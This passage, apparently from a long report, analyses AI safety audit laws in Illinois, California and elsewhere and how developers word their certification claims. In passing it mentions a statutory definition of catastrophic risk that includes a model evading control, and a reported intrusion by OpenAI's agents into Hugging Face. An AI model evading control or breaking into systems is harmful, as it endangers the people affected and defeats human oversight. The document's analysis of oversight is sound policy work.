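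SOC 2 had an easier start because security specialists already had long experience with passwords, backups and access rights. Nobody has comparable evidence on how refusal rates relate to real harm. Audits of companies' frameworks could help produce criteria that are public, measurable and independent of any one developer. To show that the criteria track safety, researchers would also have to compare test results with what happens when people use the models.

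The criticism that these reports are empty is therefore strongest against a favourable report that states only that the company "complied with its framework". A report that a company broke its framework is informative even if the framework is weak. A favourable report can also be informative if it gives the threshold, the measured result and any recent change to the rules. State of AI advises customers to demand written notice before a supplier changes its framework, and an auditor could provide a similar safeguard by printing the old threshold beside the new one. Readers of the report on version 4.2 would then see that the company complied only after lowering its limit from 95% to 80%.

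## Laws that require audits before the standards exist

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outsiders to check whether the developers followed their own safety frameworks. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, and both leave most of the criteria to the auditors. Neither legislature had a settled safety standard to write into law, so each had to decide who would set the criteria. The EU made a similar choice earlier for online platforms, as did New York City for hiring software, and their experience gives some idea of what Illinois and California can expect.

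### Which developers the Illinois law covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538, still often called by its bill number, SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

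The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

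From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Section 10(a) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the Act sets no required levels. One company could set its biological weapons threshold at the point where a model helps a novice, and another at the point where it helps a trained virologist, and both would have covered the subject. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the Act does not require any particular one.

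### Section 10(d), clause by clause

Section 10(d) requires a yearly independent audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include following the framework and also duties that the legislature wrote itself. A developer must publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. An auditor can check such duties without any theory of AI safety. For example, a developer that made a material change on 1 March and published the new version on 15 April missed the 30-day deadline.

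The 30-day rule also partly addresses the developer that lowers its refusal threshold from 95% to 80%. In Illinois, that developer would have to announce the change and give a reason, though the Act does not require the reason to be a good one.

The Act requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first term for the rules on auditing company accounts, and the Act does not define it for AI. An accounting firm would probably use the attestation standards, including AT-C 105, while an evaluation organisation might prefer something like AEF-1. Either would govern how the auditor works, but not how strong a safeguard has to be. The Act also does not specify a level of assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

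An accountant who takes this clause seriously may find the developer's framework too vague to audit. The attestation standards forbid practitioners to accept an engagement if the criteria are unsuitable, and a framework full of phrases such as "may consult experts" is a poor set of criteria. A developer with such a framework might therefore struggle to find an accountant willing to sign, which could push it to write clearer commitments or look for an auditor from another profession with looser rules.

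The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It is unclear whether a court would treat some common arrangements as a financial interest, such as free credits like those METR used in its Hugging Face investigation.

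Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. Developers may require the auditor to read these on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Developers have good reason to protect a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but an auditor who leaves with few notes will find it hard to show later how it reached its conclusion.

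The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", which the Act does not define. Suppose a developer kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework, but released a model without the biological weapons test that the framework required. It kept 97.5% of its commitments, but most readers would care more about the missing test. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements where applicable, so the missing test should appear in the report even if the auditor decides that the developer substantially complied.

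The next item is a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. This resembles the controls work in SOC 2, although the Act has no list of control criteria like the AICPA's. The assessment may be the most informative part of the report, because an auditor can find out whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release, and whether anyone could overrule that decision, without knowing the right threshold for a biological weapons test.

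The report must list the auditors, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe their method and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit". The signature makes a named person answerable for the findings, but it does not certify any model. The Act creates no certificate or mark for the developer to display.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act also allows redactions in what they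 see. Another section exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

### Misleading statements and fines

Section 10(f) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

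If the auditor reported the missing biological weapons test and the developer's website still announced that "an independent audit confirmed that we followed our framework", the developer would have little defence. If the auditor also missed the problem, the developer could cite the clean report as a reason for believing its statement, unless its managers knew the test was missing.

The rule is less useful against a weak framework. A developer that sets a threshold of 80%, meets it and reports this accurately has said nothing false. Section 10(f) would apply only if the developer made a bigger claim, such as that the audit proved its models safe.

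Because 10(f) is in the section the auditor checks, on a literal reading the auditor would also have to examine the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk. The audit would combine two of the six kinds of statement described earlier: compliance with a framework and the accuracy of published claims. Nobody will know whether auditors accept that reading until the first reports appear.

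Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, one with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for setting a lax threshold in it, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend weaker commitments.

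### Whether anyone can do these audits

Other states had considered similar requirements and dropped them. New York's legislature initially included an audit requirement in its RAISE Act but removed it during negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An early draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required an annual audit against each developer's own safety protocol, but the final law omitted this requirement.

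In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, but several technology trade groups called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) support the law but agree that there are no certified auditors. They write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The statute does not require auditors to hold a licence, and it sets up no board that could discipline a bad auditor. Like Homewood and colleagues, they see a split in skills between accounting firms and evaluation organisations, and they add that many evaluation organisations have research relationships with the developers.

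Malackowski and Malackowski think such relationships would disqualify an evaluator. The Act's wording is narrower, since it bars a financial interest and does not mention research. They founded a company that provides AI assurance, so they would benefit from the profession they want Illinois to build.

They compare the situation with earlier ones in which buyers began relying on an outsider's check instead of the seller's word. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade graded grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. By their account, people first find a way to measure something, and then a profession develops around it. If that is right, it is a worry for Illinois, because its auditors will have to use whatever each developer has written instead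 of set grades like those the grain inspectors applied.

According to the NYU center, the argument that the law is premature is weak. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement should encourage people to develop the missing methods. The audit is also "relatively modest" by design, because it checks whether a company follows its published framework and does not judge the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. The center adds that this limited scope is sensible because experts generally regard safety benchmarks as contested.

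This answers the complaint about missing safety standards well, since an auditor doesn't need a standard to find that a company skipped a test it had promised. It does less to address the shortage of auditors. An accounting firm can hire some specialists in eighteen months, but that is a short time to build a profession with shared methods and a way of removing incompetent members. The NYU center itself wants the state's emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and wants other states to go further and set standards for an adequate framework.

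### How California's SB 813 lost its certified models

California started with a more ambitious proposal, a version of SB 813 that would have let private bodies certify AI models and would have protected certified developers in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which includes the bill's successive versions, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the June 2026 draft, show how the proposal changed.

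| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the criteria | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general, each under its own plan | Certification is a defence to liability |
| Next version | The same bodies, with minimum requirements from the attorney general | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
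| First commission version | Private verifiers chosen by a new state commission, each under its own plan | No presumption |
| June 2026 version | The commission, which would write minimum and advanced standards | No presumption |
| Signed law, September 2026 | Verifiers propose their own metrics and a state agency decides whether to designate them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

If someone had lost their savings because an AI agent made a bad transfer, the first version would have let the developer defeat the claim by showing that a private body had certified the model at the time. Under the second, the injured person could still have won, but would have needed evidence that the developer had been careless despite the certificate. How well the law protected people would have depended on the quality of the certifier's criteria.

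The June 2026 draft would instead have required the state to write the missing standards. A seven-member commission would have published a minimum standard for compliance with California law and an advanced standard for systems that did substantially better. The advanced standard would have had to address whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" for its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to do this for medicine, banking, transport and every other field. It pointed out that established standards bodies use thousands of experts and take years.

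The signed law contains neither the commission nor the two standards. Some summaries are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) marks the bill as law but describes a commission that liaises with state agencies and designates verifiers, a provision from a version the legislature had abandoned.

### What the signed SB 813 requires

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 on 9 September. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating independent verification organisations. An applicant must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant is independent, has the right staff, and can assess risks and choose suitable metrics. It can suspend a verifier that makes false statements, has serious conflicts of interest or fails to follow appropriate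 standards.

The agency's role is therefore close to accreditation. It judges whether a verifier is competent and leaves much of the content of the assessment to the verifier. One verifier might propose to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and another how far it gets through a simulated cyberattack. The agency could find both competent even though their results for the same model would not be comparable.

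The law gives the agency some ways to make verifiers' standards and methods more alike. It must consider existing standards, publish its own criteria and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each verifier must report annually on its standards and methods. If most verifiers settle on similar tests, the agency could eventually base its designation criteria on those tests.

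The law expressly does not require a developer to hire a verifier, or to undergo an audit before releasing a system. It also states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system or model, and the agency must display a similar notice prominently on its website.

In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The defendant could tell the court that a verifier had examined the agent, and the owner of the lost savings could reply that the verifier never tested large transfers. The judge or jury would weigh both points. This rule suits unsettled criteria much better than the early drafts did, because the weight of the audit can depend on what the verifier did.

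### Registering auditors under AB 1405

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Ramos reports that the governor's office presented the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. The laws contain quite detailed standards for auditors' conduct but very little about what makes a system safe.

According to the chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or perform a "covered AI audit". The law defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A late draft of SB 813 had instead defined it as an audit of whether the AI system itself met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements.

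A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If there are none, the auditor can still do the audit, but must publish a description of its procedures and the basis for any claims it makes about their accuracy. It can leave out trade secrets.

Each report must give the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, ways to fix any deficiencies, and the audit's limits, including anything the auditor could not see. It must also state whether the client followed its internal safety standards, where those are within the audit's scope. The auditor then signs a statement that the audit was done as the law requires, which does not certify that the system is safe.

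Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects. As a result, when criteria are missing, an accountant must turn down the attestation engagement, while another registered auditor could take the same job, use its own method and disclose the method's limits.

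AB 1405 has stricter rules than the Illinois Act on auditors' independence and records. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, while an Illinois developer may restrict what its auditor takes away. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, though complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board.

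The registry does not create demand for audits. The Assembly committee observed in July 2026 that several California bills had included an independent AI audit, but none had become law with one. It quoted industry groups that called the existing AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded from their complaints that the main obstacle had been the lack of rules on who could audit, by what standards, and with what accountability. AB 1405 covers who can audit and how they are held accountable more fully than it covers audit standards.

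### What the governor's experts recommended

Later in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, and key work on the registry is due by 1 December 2027, about 13 months early.

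Newsom also asked a group of experts for recommendations. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one option in the order was to have a verifier check developers' safety filings against standards it deemed adequate. That would have extended the approach of SB 813, in which private verifiers choose much of what they measure.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. It instead recommends that the state set baseline standards, "not companies themselves", as quoted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, apply them throughout a model's training and use,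 and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, subject to court review.

The report recommends that the state write standards. This would restore the idea behind the June draft of SB 813, make the standards mandatory, and solve the problem of developers writing their own criteria. But in writing them, the state will face all the difficulties with tasks, harnesses, judges and thresholds that testers face now.

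The recommendations on independence could take effect sooner because they do not depend on solving those problems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also want California to consider having the state assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep their access. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to fear from writing a harsh report.

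None of this is binding without legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

No federal law in the United States fills the gap either. By July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. As the Assembly committee describes it, large developers would hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks. The adequacy check goes beyond the Illinois audit, and the verifier would need some basis for calling a framework inadequate. The draft would have a federal center develop guidelines and voluntary standards, which might eventually provide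 that basis.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes. He wanted the government to block models that fail to meet "high standards of safety", as it does with aircraft. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, an independent evaluator would read the developer's risk report, with access to unredacted evidence and the most capable models, and publish a review that included any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. A law requiring such an expert opinion could operate without a pass mark, so it would be easier to carry out with existing knowledge than a rule to block unsafe models.

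On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is a voluntary pledge, so a company that never appoints the auditor breaks no law, and a report from an auditor it does appoint has no special legal standing.

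A signatory might still violate section 10(f) of the Illinois Act if, in describing the accord, it falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its management of catastrophic risk. The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because the Act lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if that document requires independent audits on terms at least as strict.

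### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU has already required audits with incomplete criteria. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports became public in late 2024.

Auditors must give an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they cannot assess something, they have to explain why. They also reach a conclusion on each obligation, and under the European Commission's detailed rules a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that met 39 of 40 obligations would therefore get a negative opinion. In Illinois, an auditor could find that a developer with the same record had "substantially complied" and list the failure separately. The European rule makes it harder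 for a good overall record to obscure a serious failure, but a platform with one minor breach gets the same overall opinion as one with twenty major breaches.

Some of the obligations are easy to check. Platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can open the app and look for it. Others use terms that auditors have to interpret. A platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way, and its measures against systemic risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". One auditor might accept a reply within 72 hours as timely, while another might insist on 24.

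The Commission's rules require auditors to state the criteria they used for each obligation, and platforms to tell auditors which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. These requirements make the choices visible, but they also make it convenient for an auditor with a deadline to start from the platform's benchmark. Brown reports that each audit firm constructed its own criteria for algorithms, so a positive conclusion about one platform's recommendation system may mean something different from a positive conclusion about another's.

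In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) reviewed the audit provisions before the first reports came out. They warned that large traditional audit firms could come to dominate the work and reduce ambitious methods of studying algorithms to standard procedures that fit tight timetables. They based this prediction on the law and the audit industry. Brown's account of auditors who coped better with procedures than with algorithms supports part of it.

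Illinois has auditors check whether a company has a process and follows it, which is the part of the European system that worked best. It does not ask them whether safeguards are "effective". European auditors had to invent criteria to answer that kind of question.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried specifying a number for auditors to calculate. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

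The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and no other group does better. The ratio for Black applicants is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The measurement the law requires should be repeatable, with two auditors getting the same ratio from the same data.

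But the city set no pass mark. An employer meets the audit requirement whether it publishes a ratio of 0.75 or 0.20, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws in either case. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but that rule is not part of Local Law 144.

Even with a limit of 0.80, one selection could change the result in a small sample. If the 30% came from 6 selections among 20 Black applicants, selecting one more of them would raise the rate to 35% and the ratio to 0.875, turning a fail into a pass.

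Publication was supposed to make up for the missing limit by letting applicants and journalists compare employers. But when 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool was exempt.

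Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found the same uncertainty inside the industry. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves in ways that failed to protect job applicants.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

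Illinois should have less trouble identifying who must be audited, because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than whether a hiring manager relied on a score. The state must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see if a company on that list has published no audit. It will be harder to tell when a company passed its audit because the company committed to very little in its framework.

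## How attestations are worded

The wording of an audit report shows what the auditor checked and against which criteria, even if the developer committed to very little. But most customers read only the announcement on the developer's website, and some announcements suggest a much broader check than took place.

### The lines of an assurance report

Suppose the invented developer hires an accountant to check its claim that version 4.1 "refused more than 95% of harmful prompts in our internal test". A report under ISAE 3000 (Revised) would include the level of assurance, a statement about the accountant's independence and a dated signature. It would also contain lines like these, whose wording is illustrative.

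| Line | Wording | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "To the directors of the company" | The accountant wrote for the directors, so a customer may find it harder to hold the accountant to the report |
| Subject matter | "The statement about version 4.1 on the company's website" | The accountant checked one sentence about one version |
| Criteria | "The prompts in Appendix A and the definition of a refusal in Appendix B, both written by the company" | The company designed the test |
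| Date or period | "As at 3 March" | Later changes to the model are outside the report |
| Work done | "We reran every prompt once and read 200 of the recorded refusals, chosen at random" | How hard the accountant looked for errors |
| Limitations | "The model may answer the same prompt differently on another occasion" | A repeat of the test may give a different count |
| Conclusion | "In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects" | The accountant found the claim true, with reasonable assurance |

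The period an attestation covers is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, one SOC 2 report on its controls covers 1 January to 30 June 2025 and the next covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The periods are continuous, but a customer who reads the second report in December 2026 learns nothing from it about the controls after June.

### "In all material respects" and "nothing came to our attention"

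An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by the people the report is for. If the developer's log shows 962 refusals and the true number is 960, the claim of "more than 95%" is still true and the error hardly matters. But if the 962 included 30 partial answers wrongly counted as refusals, the true number is 932, or 93.2%, and the claim is false.

An accountant who reads 200 of the 962 recorded refusals, chosen at random, has less than one chance in a thousand of missing all 30 partial answers among them. For limited assurance, the accountant might read only ten, and would miss them all about 73% of the time. The accountant could then truthfully write that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest the claim was wrong, even though it was. A reader of a limited assurance report therefore needs to study the description of the work as closely as the conclusion.

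Accountants can also depart from a clean conclusion. Suppose the developer publishes five statements about version 4.1, including one about refusals in Zulu, and the accountant can't find anyone to read the Zulu answers. The accountant can give a qualified opinion that the statements are correct in all material respects "except for the possible effects" of the missing check. Readers can still rely on the other four statements.

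If the developer withholds the model and all its logs, the accountant has no basis for judging any of the five statements and must disclaim an opinion, which means reaching no conclusion. If the accountant has the evidence and finds that most of the statements are wrong, the accountant should issue an adverse opinion. In all these cases the developer could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had examined its safety claims, so readers need to find the accountant's conclusion before giving the announcement any weight.

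### What certificates contain

Certifiers either grant a certificate or withhold it, with no qualified version, and a certificate is much shorter than an assurance report. In its *Certificate* (2026), the Austrian certifier CIS confirms that the "artificial intelligence management system" of two software companies, one in Vienna and one in Sofia, is in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001:2023. This confirmation is about the management system. The certificate gives the version and date of the companies' Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls they chose, but readers need the statement itself to know what those controls are.

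A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, has a more detailed scope. It covers the management system supporting all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including those that use other suppliers' models. It also names the company's roles (AI provider and AI user) and a single site in San Jose. According to the small print, A-LIGN has not certified any product, whether in scope or not, though someone who read only the list of products might conclude that it had.

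Some certifiers limit their claims even further. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025) for Google's quality management system, which is separate from Google's AI certificate, states that sample-based assessments have inherent limits. It also disclaims any assurance about how the certified organisation performs.

### Common phrases and what they commit the speaker to

Companies describe these documents with a small set of phrases. The middle column below gives the least that each phrase can reasonably mean.

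| Phrase | What it commits the speaker to | What the reader still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified to" a standard | A third party granted a certificate, and it is still valid | Does it cover the company, a process or the product? |
| "Conforms with" a standard | The subject meets every requirement that applies to it | Who checked, if anyone? |
| "Aligned with" a standard | The speaker's practice resembles the standard | Which requirements does it not meet? |
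| "Based on" a standard | The speaker started from the standard | What did the speaker change? |
| "Independently tested" | Someone outside the company ran a test | Which test, on which version, with what result? |
| "Audited" | An auditor examined something | Against what criteria, and what did the auditor conclude? |

OpenAI's web pages word some claims more precisely than others. In its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI writes that its information security management system "conforms to the requirements" of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, and it names the three services covered. A customer can look up the standard and check whether the service they use is on the list. Elsewhere in the portal, OpenAI says only that its products are certified.

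OpenAI writes on its *Security & privacy* page that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business AI products and models. A company could say this without an outside audit, but the page also displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". ISO/IEC 42001 was not on OpenAI's July 2026 list of audit programmes. The *Security & privacy* page has no date, and a customer who needs to rely on the certificate should ask to see it.

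The word "evaluated" can also leave unclear who did the evaluation. On the same page, OpenAI writes that the STAR registry, a public list of cloud providers' security practices, has "evaluated" its business products and API. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) describes the listing as a self-assessment based on a questionnaire, which in ISO's terms is a first-party declaration. The badge on OpenAI's page also reads "Self-Assessment".

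OpenAI lists all these items under the heading "Our accreditations". Strictly speaking, certifiers are accredited, and companies like OpenAI receive certificates and reports. The mistake is common and usually harmless, but it can make a company sound like an authority on the standard instead of an auditor's customer.

### Named and implied standards

A named standard has an issuer, a title or number, and an edition, so a reader can find it and see what it requires. A small error in the citation makes this harder. For example, A-LIGN's certificate cites "ISO/IEC 170201-1", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

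Readers can't look up an implied standard. "Industry standards", "best practice" and "state of the art" suggest that experts agree on a set of requirements, without identifying the experts or the requirements. OpenAI writes that it regularly evaluates its models against "industry benchmarks". An outsider would need the names of the benchmarks to repeat the tests, and the scores to tell whether the models did well.

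An implied standard can be a fair summary if the details are nearby. OpenAI's statement that its controls "align with industry standards for security and confidentiality" is vague by itself, but a few lines later the company names SOC 2 and the categories of controls the accountants examined. OpenAI gives no such details near its reference to industry benchmarks.

"State of the art" may mean the best available method or just the highest score so far, and neither is necessarily good enough for safety. A filter that lets through 8% of requests for help making a toxic chemical is state of the art if nobody has built a better one. The claim also goes out of date as soon as someone builds a better filter, whereas a reader can still look up the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 after a new one replaces it.

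### Announcements of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

IBM has described one certificate in two different ways. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification*, Gauthier and Leist write that it is for the AI management system of Granite, IBM's family of openly available language models. They report that Schellman's certification process took less than three months and found no nonconformities. They also write that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models", which could mean either that the management system covers work on those models or that the models themselves passed.

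In *IBM Granite 4.0*, the launch post for the next generation of models, Soule and Bergmann call them the "first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification". They explain further down that the auditors examined IBM's development process. But in the same paragraph as the certification, they also write that organisations can build confidently with the models "even in high-stakes contexts". A hospital could not learn from a management system certificate how often Granite gives dangerous medical advice.

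The shorter version is the one that spread. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that the models "are ISO 42001 certified" and attributes the certification to ISO, which writes standards but does not issue certificates. Such errors need not be deliberate. "The management system for Granite" is a clumsy phrase, and writers who shorten it can shift the claim from the management system to the model.

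ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, put a broad claim about its certification and the certification's exact scope on the same page. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025) writes that the certification validates that the company's "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". According to a footnote, the scope "is limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System" supporting those capabilities. The footnote also lists the company's roles and the version of its Statement of Applicability. It is attached to an earlier sentence that already mentions the management system, while the sentence about capabilities, which the page repeats in large type, has no footnote.

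Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, correctly reports that the company's AI management system was certified, then tells customers that the certificate gives them further assurance that Google's AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". Google Cloud describes several products, including the Gemini app, as certified on its compliance page for the standard. It acknowledges in the next sentence that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so it is difficult to see what safety requirement the app could have passed.

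In its announcement, Anthropic describes the certificate as covering its management system, but also writes that it "underscores our commitment to AI safety". Its list of the certified framework's elements includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. A reader learns that the company has a testing process, but not which tests it ran or their results.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a more modest claim in its answers to customers' questions, where it writes that an independent third party has validated that the company is "taking proactive steps to manage risks". In a 2025 version of the same page, AWS states that the certificate covers its AI management process for a list of services, and warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". In November 2025, AWS reported a surveillance audit with "no findings". This is a good result for the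 management system, but it does not mean that anyone looked for faults in the models and found none.

### DNV's two descriptions of ISO/IEC 42001

Certifiers sell certification, and they sometimes describe it as broadly as their clients do. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page advertising the service, says a certificate demonstrates a company's "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" development and use of AI. Read literally, this is a claim about the company's commitment, and a company with that commitment can still release a dangerous model.

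Another page, DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, calls the standard a "process governance tool" and contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which has "a marked product focus". This description matches the text of the standard much better.

The two pages partly overlap. The service page repeatedly mentions process governance, and the other page also claims that the standard helps companies demonstrate that their AI systems are trustworthy. Both are weakest where they move from a company's processes to the AI systems it produces. DNV writes on the service page that companies apply process governance "to ensure that AI solutions are safe, reliable and ethical". That is a reasonable aim for a management system, but a certificate does not show that the company achieved it.

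### Rules on marks and seals

ISO/IEC 17021-1 limits what certified companies may claim. Under clause 8.3 of the 2015 edition, which EY CertifyPoint cites on its 2025 certificate, a company may not put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that could suggest the product conforms. Material accompanying a product may state that the company has a certified management system, but the statement must name the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier, and must not imply that the product is certified.

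Certifiers write these rules into their contracts and certificates. A-LIGN states that its certificate "shall in no way imply" that the client's products, processes or services are certified. It also bars the client from using the certificate number or marks on products or with documents about them. EY CertifyPoint (2026) requires any promotion that uses its certificate to keep to the scope and nature of the certification.

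Under the 2015 text, IBM could write on a page about Granite that "IBM's AI management system for Granite is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by Schellman". The phrase "first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification" is much harder to reconcile with the rule, because it presents the models as certified rather than the management system.

The certifier is responsible for acting on misleading claims. It can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or go to court. But the company is the certifier's customer, and publicity for the certificate is also publicity for the certifier. IBM's announcement quotes Schellman's chief executive calling the certification a major milestone for Granite and for AI generally. She also refers to IBM as one of the first open-source "model providers to be certified", which implies that the company, rather than its models, was certified.

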